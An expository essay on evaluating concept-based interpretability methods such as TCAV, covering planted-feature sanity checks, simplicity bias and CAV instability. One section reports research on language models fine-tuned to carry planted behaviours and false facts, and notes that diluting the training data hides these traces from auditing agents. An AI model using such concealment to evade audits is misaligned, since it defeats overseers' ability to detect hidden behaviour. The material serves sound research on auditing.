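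Finally, the task can make a check uninformative, as two critiques of the randomisation check show. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map that highlights the digit can be correct for a trained network and look the same for an untrained one. They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell incomplete digits from whole ones. On this task, the Guided Backpropagation maps for the trained and untrained networks clearly differed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that Guided Backpropagation located the regions that matter to a network's output better than several gradient-based methods, although it scores worse than they do on the randomisation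 check. Part of their explanation is that some networks have connections that bypass the randomised layers, so much of the output is preserved and an accurate map should be too. They also show that the usual similarity measure gives noisy maps better scores, so maps of random numbers do extremely well. Neither group disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that this condition is "too weak" to separate the existing methods, and Binder and colleagues would keep the check as a yes-or-no test but not use it to rank methods.

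These objections show that a method need not pass any particular check. An explanation of a model must still depend on the model, but a small change in a picture after randomisation is only fallible evidence that this dependence is missing. When a method fails a check, the experimenter should therefore examine the check before discarding the method.

Passing a sanity check can still be useful evidence despite these objections. A medical test that misses 5 percent of cases and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of healthy people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a diagnosis, but doctors would still find it useful. The hard check above has the same error rates. The objections are damaging only when reliable and unreliable methods pass about equally often, or when nobody knows how often either does. The pass rates are unknown for most checks on concept importance methods, so the sceptics'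 complaint is fair for the existing evidence, but not for sanity checks in general.

### Reliable for which use

Reliability is also not a single property, although the calculations treated it as one. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) illustrates this with the mean and the median. Nobody would run a benchmark to decide which is the better summary, because people know what each one measures and choose according to their question. A benchmark can show how an explanation method behaves, but someone still has to say what the method's output means and what they want to know.

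Adebayo and colleagues included this in their original argument. They reject a method for tasks that need the property it lacks, but allow that an explanation depending only on a network's architecture could be useful where the architecture is what matters. They describe their paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

According to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), Mayo's severe tests similarly warrant only local claims, tied to the conditions of the experiment. The paper also reports an objection by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues. If a general theory passes severely only when all its local claims do, then every further claim makes the whole theory less probable. Three independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a 0.73 probability of all being true. Mayo can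 answer that severity was never meant to measure probability. But the objection is still a good reason for someone choosing a method to ask about the one local claim they usually need, rather than whether the method is reliable in general.

Two hypothetical methods could both pass a check that uses a planted hospital tag. The broad method gives a high score to any concept the network encodes, while the narrow method does so only for concepts that reverse most predictions when changed. The network encodes the tag, and changing it reverses most predictions, so both methods score it highly and the check can't distinguish them.

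**Confirming a suspected reliance.** A doctor wants to check her suspicion that a model reads the tag. A high score from the narrow method would support it, but a high score from the broad method would not, because the network may encode the tag without using it. The important error here is a false positive, so a good check needs the test that the caption experiment lacked.

An engineer who can fix only one problem wants to know which concept matters most. The broad method would rank concepts by how well the network encodes them, and the narrow one would give the same low score to every concept below its threshold. A check with a single planted feature can't expose either fault, so the check needs several concepts whose reference effects differ by known amounts. A random ordering of five concepts would be correct only one time in 120, so a correct ranking would be good evidence that the method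 doesn't order them at random. But if the network also happened to encode the more important concepts better, the broad method could rank them correctly too, so a correct ranking would be weak evidence against it.

Suppose a regulator wants assurance that a model does not use a patient's ethnicity. The broad method is more useful here than the narrow one, because a network is less likely to use a concept that it does not appear to encode. A low score from the narrow method shows only that ethnicity does not dominate the predictions. Mayo (2004) argues that a test indicates that an error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected the error if it were present.

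Suppose the regulator starts with a probability of 0.6 that the model does not rely on ethnicity, 0.3 that it relies on it weakly and 0.1 that it relies on it strongly. Suppose also that the narrow method returns a low score in 90, 60 and 5 percent of these cases respectively. After a low score, the probability of strong reliance falls from 0.10 to about 0.01, but the probability of weak reliance falls only from 0.30 to 0.25. A planted-feature check with a dominant tag could have verified the 5 percent figure for strong reliance, but the regulator's remaining doubt depends almost entirely on the 60 percent figure for weak reliance.

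## Why planted features are easier to find than natural concepts

The regulator can apply an error rate measured with a hospital tag to ethnicity or a clinical sign only if those concepts are about as easy to find as a tag. If planted features are easier to find, more unreliable methods will pass the check, so a pass will be weaker evidence that a method is reliable. Planted features have several advantages over natural concepts, some much better supported than others.

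### Networks learn the simpler feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) study which feature a network learns when a simple one and a more complex one are both available. For example, colour is enough to tell white swans from bears, except for polar bears. Shape would be more accurate, but it requires a more complicated rule. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side of zero, and four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

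One dataset from Shah and colleagues joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Every image in one class pairs a zero with a car, and every image in the other pairs a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on these pairs, then randomised either the digit or the photograph in the test images so that it no longer matched the class. Accuracy fell to chance when the digits were randomised but did not change when the photographs were. The photographs were learnable, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the photographs. In another dataset, a network relied entirely on one simple feature even though each of the 249 complex features available predicted the label perfectly.

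Like the digit in this experiment, a pasted tag looks the same every time, and a network can detect it with a simple rule.

A network can rely on a simple feature even when it is less accurate than the alternatives. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the simple feature was right 95 percent of the time and several complex ones were always right. Their networks reached about 95 percent accuracy on test data, which dropped to 50 percent when the simple feature was randomised. Whether a network uses a simple feature probably depends on how hard the alternative is to learn. In Goyal and colleagues' bar experiment, the network ignored a colour cue that was right 90 percent of the time, but the alternative was the orientation of a bar, which is also easy to learn. The complex features in Shah and colleagues' dataset each needed six cuts. In the X-ray study, the alternative to the tag was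 the maturity of the bones, which is hard to judge.

Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that misleading features in real data are simple, and their own evidence comes from datasets they constructed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers often demonstrate simplicity bias on such datasets, where features are easier to define. A digit is clearly simpler than a photograph of a truck, but nobody can say how much simpler a tag is than "irregular streaks" in a mole.

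*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can also do harm in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because some groups' examples are more complex for the model than others'. Natural data therefore contain both simple and complex features too. Planted features and natural concepts differ only in degree, and some natural concepts will be relatively simple.

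### Simple features take up more of the representation

Simplicity also affects how a network stores the features it uses. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to give two answers through separate outputs. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks gave both answers perfectly on new data. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations each feature accounted for. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the figures at over 50 percent for the easy feature and around 5 percent for the hard one.

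Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy features first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads its traces over more dimensions. Frequency also matters, since features present in half of the examples took up more of the representation than equally difficult ones present in a tenth. A planted tag has all of these advantages because it is simple and the experimenter can put it on as many images as she likes.

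A hard feature does not necessarily get a low sensitivity in TCAV. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along each feature's direction, they could reverse either answer without changing the other, and much smaller steps were enough for the hard feature. A step of fixed length in the right direction may therefore change the output more for the hard feature than for the easy one, but that direction is difficult to find.

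In a hypothetical layer with two features, feature A moves the activations by 4 units along one axis when it is present, and feature B moves them by 1 unit along another. An analyst wants a CAV for B and collects 30 pictures with B and 30 without. By chance, A is present in 18 of the first set and 12 of the second. The difference between the average activations is then 1 along B's axis and 4 × (18/30 − 12/30) = 0.8 along A's. Scaling this difference to length one gives a CAV with 0.78 along B's axis and 0.62 along A's, so its TCAV score will depend on both features. If A occurs in half of all pictures, an imbalance at least this large will occur in about one pair of sets in six.

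Now suppose she wants a CAV for A, and the pictures are accidentally imbalanced in B. The averages of the two sets differ by 4 along A's axis and only 0.2 along B's, so the CAV points almost entirely along A. The same imbalance distorts the CAV of a weakly represented concept far more. A classifier that takes the spread of the points into account can do better than subtracting averages, but with only 30 pictures in each set it can't remove the problem entirely.

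The easiest feature to learn isn't always the one a network represents most strongly. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly. ResNets, a widely used type of network with connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly. This reversed again when the images contained three objects and the task changed. In the small networks, one combination of training settings even gave the hard feature a slight advantage. An experimenter who plants a coloured tag in a ResNet therefore can't assume that the tag will dominate the representation. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their networks to output every feature they measured, so the figures may not apply to concepts that a network uses only as intermediate steps, such as stripes in a zebra classifier.

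Ramaswamy and colleagues provide more direct evidence about concepts in photographs. They trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from a network's features, then compared how well the classifiers did this with how well a network recognises the classes that those concepts are used to explain. They measured both with normalised average precision, which reflects how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. For a standard collection of objects, parts, colours and textures, the median was 7.6 percent, against 37.5 percent for the scene classes. For attributes of birds it was 2.3 percent, against 65.9 percent for the bird classes.

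One explanation of the class "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". It therefore seems unlikely that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising these objects.

The comparison somewhat favors the classes, because their figures come from networks trained on those classes, while the concept figures come from a linear classifier on features learned for another task. But a CAV is also that kind of classifier, so an analyst using TCAV has the same disadvantage. Some natural concepts are easier to detect. Nicolson and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs encoded stripes so clearly that their CAVs were over 96 percent accurate in every layer they tested. That is as good as the result for their computer-drawn shapes, which was above 93 percent.

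### Clean examples of the concept

A researcher who plants a tag has the program that pastes it, so she can make a copy of any X-ray that differs only in the tag. Subtracting the activations of one version from those of the other cancels everything the two share. In the invented layer, A would be present in both versions or in neither, so the unwanted 0.8 would disappear and the CAV would point exactly along B.

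Anyone who plants a feature can use this advantage, though Kim and colleagues did not use it for their caption CAVs. The nearest equivalent for natural concepts is Goyal and colleagues' generative editing, which can introduce correlated concepts.

Without pairs of images that differ only in the concept, the result depends on which photographs the analyst has. Ramaswamy and colleagues took one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and trained concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same 32 concepts on two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The CAVs recognised their concepts well within each collection, averaging 92 on ADE20k and 88 on Pascal, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, an angle of roughly 85 degrees. Unrelated vectors would be at 90 degrees.

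| Concept | Angle between the two CAVs | Accuracy of CAV, Pascal (AUC) | Accuracy of CAV, ADE20k (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 91.4° | 83 | 93 |
| Bag | 89.7° | 75 | 79 |
| Pole | 86.6° | 79 | 89 |
| Box | 85.1° | 80 | 83 |
| Ceiling | 74.5° | 93 | 97 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the image collections is responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of those in ADE20k. They found a similar problem with NetDissect, which labels individual neurons with concepts. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels depending on the collection, including one labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

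Two CAVs with low similarity can still have similar TCAV scores, because a layer with hundreds of units has many directions that separate the same pictures, and the output could rise along both CAVs. But the scores can also differ, because the sensitivity is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV, and two nearly perpendicular CAVs can have different dot products with the same gradient. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept pictures that resemble the model's training data. An experimenter who plants a tag can easily follow this advice by pasting the tag onto images from the training distribution.

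The choice of comparison images also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in photographs of skin, then made CAVs for 12 concepts that experts had labelled, such as irregular streaks, using 70 images for each. With random skin images for comparison, the CAVs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent with comparison images that experts had marked as lacking the concept, but concepts with opposite meanings then often had the most similar CAVs. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures resembled the one for irregular vascular structures more than any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this was because the two concepts shared a comparison set, and they conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores.

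Many of these meaningless scores looked convincing. They agreed across layers, and atypical signs raised the score for malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect. Checking whether the results made medical sense would therefore not have revealed the problem. Nor would a check with a pasted tag, because it is always clear which images have the tag.

### Concepts that occur together

In the Elements dataset, every image contains several shapes, and the experimenter controls their colour, brightness, size, texture and position. The experimenter can therefore vary how two concepts are correlated without changing anything else. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the dataset. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs became slightly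 similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

Even the slight similarity affected the TCAV scores. In the second version, red got a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the class is not defined by colour. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the CAVs and think it unlikely that the network used red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But that accuracy shows only that the network does not need red. Everything red in this dataset is a triangle, so red could still raise the network's confidence. Recolouring the shapes and measuring the change in output would show whether it does.

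A planted tag can have this problem too, even though it has no natural connection with anything. The tag in the X-ray study appeared on all the pre-puberty hands, so in the training data it always came with immature bones, much as red came with triangles. But the experimenter can break the connection afterwards by pasting the tag onto adult hands when she makes her concept examples. If the network relies on the tag alone, it also has less need to represent the bones, which leaves less for the tag to overlap with.

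Natural concepts are connected in ways that are harder to break. Some tend to appear together, like blue and the sky, and others exclude each other. Nicolson and colleagues often found that the CAVs of mutually exclusive concepts pointed in partly opposite directions. A CAV for red therefore also means "not blue" and "not green", so a high score for red could partly reflect a network's response to blue.

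Position can cause similar errors. Nicolson and colleagues defined a class called "striped triangles on the left" and made one CAV from images with stripes on the left and another from images with stripes on the right. The left-hand CAV scored high, while the right-hand one often scored no differently from random CAVs. Both results are reasonable because position mattered for this class. Errors arise when the concept images happen to show the concept mostly in one position. In the skin images, the CAV for dark borders depended mostly on the top edge. Flipping the concept images at random made the CAV more accurate but barely reduced this imbalance. A tag that is always in the same corner avoids the problem if the concept examples also have it there.

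Some weaknesses of CAVs affect planted features as well as natural concepts. For example, an analyst has to choose a layer, and CAVs from different layers can lead to opposite conclusions about the same concept. This is partly because layers are not linear. Many units output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Adding 1 to such a unit's input doesn't change its output if the input was −3, but raises the output by 1 if the input was 1. No single step in the next layer can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a step can match exactly for every input only if the function connecting the layers is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats along the CAV, which is unlikely in practice.

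The measure of how far the layers agree is |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above that of random CAVs. It is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. If 6 of 8 layers are above, it is 0.5.

| | Elements | Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Concept and class pairs scoring 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
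| Concept and class pairs scoring 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

The drawn shapes were, if anything, less consistent than the photographs. The small gap in the means is weak evidence because the concepts and networks also differed, but these results show no sign that synthetic concepts are easier. A planted-feature check that covers several layers could expose this weakness.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

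Researchers also plant behaviours in language models, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. They use these models, called model organisms, to test whether interpretability methods can find what was planted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice on subjects such as money or medicine, six were trained for a game in which the model hides a word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

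The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five positions (roughly words) in the text, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences. When they translated this average into words, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top word was "Culinary". The average should have contained little about the fine-tuning subject if training had changed only how the model handles that subject. The researchers also added the average back into the activations while the model was writing. With this change, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

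To test how useful these traces are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second AI model graded its answers from 1 to 5. With the traces and up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions. A grade of 4 or better required specific details, and 30 percent of answers reached it with the traces, compared with 1 percent without.

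The likely cause is overfitting. All the documents in a narrow dataset share a subject, so a model can predict them better by keeping that subject always active. When the researchers restored the original model's activations along the trace, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models tested this way also got better at predicting ordinary text.

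These results raise a concern that also applies to concept scores, although they are not about TCAV. If the subject of baking is active in every text, a method can find it without detecting the planted behaviour, and may fail on a behaviour that a model acquired in normal training. Minder and colleagues found weaker traces after training for a moderately specialised field, and little or no trace after the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. The traces also came from comparing two versions of a model, which someone auditing a finished product may be unable to do.

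A proposed remedy is to mix ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten special documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, although the decline was large for only one of the three models tested.

### Making planted features harder to find

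A general reply to the criticism of planted features is that experimenters control how conspicuous the features are. They can mix in ordinary text, make a feature faint, vary its form or correlate it with other concepts. The second version of Elements includes such correlations, and it exposed a fault in TCAV that would not have shown up in a dataset without them.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, planted a feature that has no shape or location. They raised the contrast of every image of cancerous tissue in a set of lymph node slides and left the images of healthy tissue unchanged. As a reference, they changed each image's contrast by 3 percent, an amount "nearly imperceptible to the human eye", and recorded how the network's prediction changed. They then compared TCAV with their own method, RCAV, which takes a larger step along the CAV and measures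 the actual change in output instead of the gradient. RCAV correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast in 92 percent of pairs, while TCAV did so in 45 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

In a second dataset, Pfau and colleagues put spirals over pictures of T-shirts and different patterns over pictures of other clothes, then blended the patterns in small steps to measure the reference effect. RCAV's figure fell to 64 percent, and TCAV's was 53 percent. The same method can look excellent or mediocre depending on what the experimenter plants. TCAV was not designed for this comparison, since its score is meant to describe a whole class rather than single images, and Pfau and colleagues had an interest in showing that their method was better. But the experiment shows that a planted feature can be useful without being obvious, and that a less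 obvious one can reveal differences between methods.

Some real shortcuts are as simple as planted ones. A real hospital tag, for example, looks much like a pasted one. In the skin images, Nicolson and colleagues tested three features unrelated to the disease (rulers, dark corners and dark borders). The CAVs for these were 80 to 90 percent accurate, compared with 60 to 75 percent for the clinical signs. The researchers suggest that simplicity explains the difference. Clearer labels may also have contributed, because anyone can see whether a picture contains a ruler, while whether streaks are "irregular" is a matter of judgement. In either case, a planted tag is a reasonable stand-in for a ruler in a sanity check, but a poor one for irregular streaks.

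This reply has a limit. As a planted feature becomes fainter or less regular, the network is less likely to learn it, as the false facts in the diluted training data showed, and the experimenter has to discard the models that did not learn it. If she applies Adebayo and colleagues' threshold for the spurious score, she tests even a faint signal only in networks that rely on it heavily.

TCAV gave rulers a positive influence on the melanoma prediction in one layer and a negative influence in a later one. Poor concept detection doesn't explain the difference, because both CAVs were accurate, and their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. Nobody had deliberately made this network rely on rulers, and it may have done so only slightly or not at all.

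## Why weak reliance is harder to measure than strong reliance

TCAV counts how often a sensitivity is positive, and the sign is easier to get right when the sensitivity is large. A CAV trained on a few dozen pictures never points in exactly the right direction, so every sensitivity computed from it has some error. An error of 0.3 can't change the sign of a sensitivity whose true value is 2, but it can make a true value of 0.1 negative, and TCAV then fails to count that input as positive. A planted tag that dominates a network's predictions usually produces large sensitivities, so a check that uses one tests TCAV where sign errors are least likely.

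### How many pictures a weak concept needs

Schnoor and colleagues model this error with a normal distribution. Take one input and imagine training its CAV again and again, each time on N fresh pictures. The sensitivities scatter around a mean μ with variance σ²/N. The mean is the value that an unlimited supply of pictures would give, and σ sets how noisy the estimate is. If μ is positive, the sign is right with probability

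P(correct sign) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2) = 0.977. The table applies the formula to three invented concepts and a neutral one, for which it gives the chance of a positive sign.

| Pictures (N) | Strong, μ/σ = 0.5 | Medium, μ/σ = 0.1 | Weak, μ/σ = 0.02 | Neutral, μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.7% | 65.5% | 53.2% | 50% |
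| 400 | >99.9% | 97.7% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 97.7% | 50% |

An analyst needs 16 pictures to get the sign right 97.7 percent of the time for the strong concept and 10,000 for the weak one. The weak concept is 25 times weaker but needs 625 times as many pictures, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the concept's strength. For the neutral concept, the measured sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however many pictures the analyst uses.

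Most analysts could not collect 10,000 suitable pictures, because N includes examples of the concept as well as random pictures. Random pictures are easy to find, but Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concepts, has only about 50 examples per concept on average. If the CAV is the difference between the two groups' averages, its variance is the sum of one part from each group, and each part shrinks only as its own group grows. If the two groups are equally varied, 50 concept pictures and unlimited random ones give the same precision as 100 of each, or N = 200. At that precision, the weak concept gets the right sign 61 percent of the time.

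The normal approximation is good for a single input when N is large, but less certain with a few dozen pictures. Also, μ is the sensitivity along the average CAV, which may mix the concept with others that occur alongside it. If it does, using more pictures only gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity to the mixture.

### Why the score can stay unstable as the CAV improves

Schnoor and colleagues build on *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, in which Wenkmann and Garreau study what happens when an analyst keeps the same concept pictures and adds more random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau assume that the CAV approaches a fixed direction as the number of random pictures, N, grows. From this and a few technical conditions, they prove that the CAV's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many random pictures cut it to a tenth. The variance of each input's sensitivity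 falls at the same rate, because the sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a gradient that doesn't change.

The TCAV score may not improve in this way. If an input's sensitivity is at or near zero, a tiny change in the CAV can still change its sign. All inputs in a class share the same CAV, so many signs can change together, and averaging over the class does not cancel the error.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on networks for photographs, income data, film reviews, and combined images and text. They varied N from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the experiment ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as predicted. In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about constant or fell at first and then levelled off. They summarised each result with a curve of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain with unlimited random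 pictures. The last column of the table shows b converted to a standard deviation.

| Network and concepts | How the CAV was computed | Fitted variance of the TCAV score | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, three textures | Logistic regression | 0.0396/N + 0.00134 | 0.04 |
| Film reviews, types of adjective | Logistic regression | 0.329/N + 0.0226 | 0.15 |
| Film reviews, same layer | Difference of averages | 0.449/N + 0.00000002 | <0.001 |
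| Income, "male" | Support vector machine | 1.31/N + 0.098 | 0.31 |

A standard deviation of 0.31 is very large for a score between 0 and 1, since one run could give 0.8 and the next 0.4. But the two rows for film reviews show that the floor can be avoided. With the same network, layer and concepts, it practically disappeared when the CAV was computed as a difference of averages.

A variance curve that looks flat between 10 and 300 pictures may still fall with more pictures. In the normal model, only an exactly neutral input stays unstable however many pictures are used. For the weak concept in the first table, the variance of a single vote falls from 0.249 at N = 10 to 0.232 at N = 300, which would look flat on a plot. An analyst with 300 pictures can't tell this weak concept from a neutral input, and the sign is unreliable in both cases.

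The choice of CAV can matter even when the network depends on the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compares two kinds of CAV on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds for which the right answer is known. It measures the TCAV score's distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs, which are equivalent to a difference of averages, reached this maximum on two networks, but CAVs from ordinary linear classifiers did not. For the concept "wing" in one network, noise in the classifier's CAV made the overall sensitivity negative when it should have been positive.

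### What repeated runs and the significance test repair

The usual remedy is to average the scores from repeated runs. If the runs are independent, averaging *s* of them divides the variance by *s*. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by splitting 2,000 random pictures into more and more sets. They recommend many runs with a modest number of pictures each to get a stable TCAV score.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute this advice. Splitting a fixed number of pictures among several CAVs makes each one noisier, which moves the average score towards 0.5. Suppose an analyst has 400 pictures for the medium concept and considers a single input. One CAV trained on all of them gives an expected score of 0.977 with a standard deviation of 0.149. Splitting the pictures into 25 sets of 16 reduces the standard deviation to 0.095 but lowers the expected score to 0.655. The second result is more reproducible,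 but it makes the concept look much less important. Scores from repeated runs are therefore comparable only if each CAV was trained on the same number of pictures.

The significance test is meant to keep analysts from mistaking noise for an effect. With 500 runs of 16 fresh pictures each and Kim and colleagues' threshold of 0.025, it would flag a neutral concept only 2.5 percent of the time. But it would detect the weak concept only 21 percent of the time, so a nonsignificant result is poor evidence that the network ignores a concept.

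In practice, the false alarm rate can be much higher because the runs share one set of concept pictures. Suppose 50 concept pictures stay the same while each run draws 50 new random ones, and the two groups are equally varied. The concept pictures then typically add as much error as the random ones, but their error is the same in all 500 runs, so repeating the runs can't remove it. For a neutral concept and a single input, the share of runs with a positive sign is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the concept would test as significant about 90 percent of the time. The rate for a whole class depends on how similar its gradients are.

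Using more concept pictures reduces this error. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the size of the concept set, larger sets generally gave more stable CAVs and sensitivities, although the TCAV scores improved less smoothly. They warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

### Replacing the vote with a smoother score

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which replaces the 0 or 1 that each input contributes to the score with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity. A sensitivity far from zero still contributes nearly 0 or 1, but one close to zero contributes about 0.5. A larger α makes the transition steeper. As α approaches zero, every score approaches 0.5, and as α grows without limit, the method approaches ordinary TCAV.

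They derive two values for α. The first, α† = √N/σ, makes the score equal the probability that μ is positive, assuming all values of μ were equally plausible beforehand. The second, α* = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, gives the same expected score as averaging *s* separate CAVs but needs only one CAV, trained on all the pictures. The table shows an invented case with N = 100, σ = 1 and *s* = 5, which gives α† = 10 and α* = 5.

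| Sensitivity S | Ordinary vote | Score with α† | Score with α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| −0.02 | 0 | 0.421 | 0.460 |

A change in sensitivity from 0.02 to −0.02 reverses the ordinary vote but lowers the other two scores by only 0.16 and 0.08. To score a whole class, the method divides each input's sensitivity by its own standard error, because noise differs between inputs, then applies Φ and averages the results.

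For a neutral concept, the ordinary vote has a variance of 0.25 at every N, which is the largest variance a number between 0 and 1 can have. With α*, the variance is about a third lower than that of repeated runs. The ratio of the two variances is 2/3 for two runs and approaches 0.64 as the number of runs grows.

This is a useful improvement, but adding more pictures still doesn't make a neutral input's score converge to 0.5. Both formulas make the curve steeper as N grows, which cancels the benefit of the more precise CAV. With α†, a neutral input's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.9 one time in ten for any N. With a fixed α, the score would converge, but it would no longer be the probability that μ is positive.

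Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with species and attributes. They used ten attributes, ten species, three versions of the network, and 40, 160 or 400 pictures for the CAVs. In each setting they compared the methods on the same 250 newly drawn sets of pictures, with five runs for the averaged version of TCAV. The score with α* had the lowest variance and closely matched the average of repeated runs, while ordinary TCAV varied most. The variance of the class scores fell with N for every method, though generally more slowly than 1/N. Smoothing barely changed how the methods ranked the concepts.

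The experiment tested agreement with CAVs built from larger sets of pictures, not with a measured effect of changing the birds. One reference used the difference between all pictures with and without an attribute, so it could partly reflect which species had the attribute. The other compared pictures within each species and averaged the differences. The two references often disagreed considerably about how many inputs had a positive sensitivity. α† did particularly well against the first, and α* was more robust against the second. Smoothing can account for noise in a CAV but can't correct a CAV that represents the wrong thing. Some of the smoothed scores moved slightly further from the second reference as N grew, because less random error made the systematic difference easier to see.

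### Strong and weak reliance can get the same score

Even a perfectly stable sign doesn't show how much a concept matters. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a golf ball classifier in which "grass" and "dimples" have identical TCAV scores, although one contributes far more to the prediction. Similarly, a tag in a planted-feature check can score 1.0 whether the network relies on it strongly or weakly. A high score therefore shows that TCAV detected the tag, but not that TCAV would rank it correctly against other concepts.

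More pictures can make this problem worse. In the first table, the strong and medium concepts have expected votes of 0.977 and 0.655 with 16 pictures, but both are practically 1 with 10,000. The scores differ with 16 pictures because noise in the CAV keeps the weaker concept's score down, and a more precise CAV has less of that noise. The score with α† has the same limitation, because the probability that μ is positive approaches 1 for any positive μ, however small.

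Kim and colleagues noted in their original paper that a measure could take the size of the sensitivities into account. The obvious choice is to average them, but Schrouff and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The sensitivities have no known scale, so it is unclear whether 0.4 is large. A sensitivity is also a local slope, which can differ greatly from a concept's total effect. Suppose a hospital tag raises a class's logit by 5, but the logit levels off once the tag is half as visible as usual. On a normal tagged X-ray the slope is zero, although removing the tag would lower the logit by 5. The signs of the sensitivities can therefore be as unreliable for a concept the network uses heavily as for a neutral one.

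De Santis and colleagues address this by adding up slopes along a path from an all-zero set of activations to the actual ones, usually in 300 steps. The path includes the steep part of the curve, so the contributions of all the activations add up to the total change in the logit. The method then weights these contributions by how closely they match the concept. Because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap, the same contribution can be counted for both, so the results are still not shares of a prediction.

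### Detection at several strengths

Because the detection rate depends so much on the strength of reliance, researchers should report the rate as a curve plotted against strength. The table gives such a curve for the significance test in the normal model, with one input and 500 runs of 16 fresh pictures each.

| Strength (μ/σ) | Chance that the test is significant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 6% |
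| 0.02 | 21% |
| 0.03 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 91% |
| 0.5 | >99.9% |

A check at a strength of 0.5 would almost always give a pass. It would provide no information about the steep part of the curve, where the detection rate falls from 91 to 6 percent.

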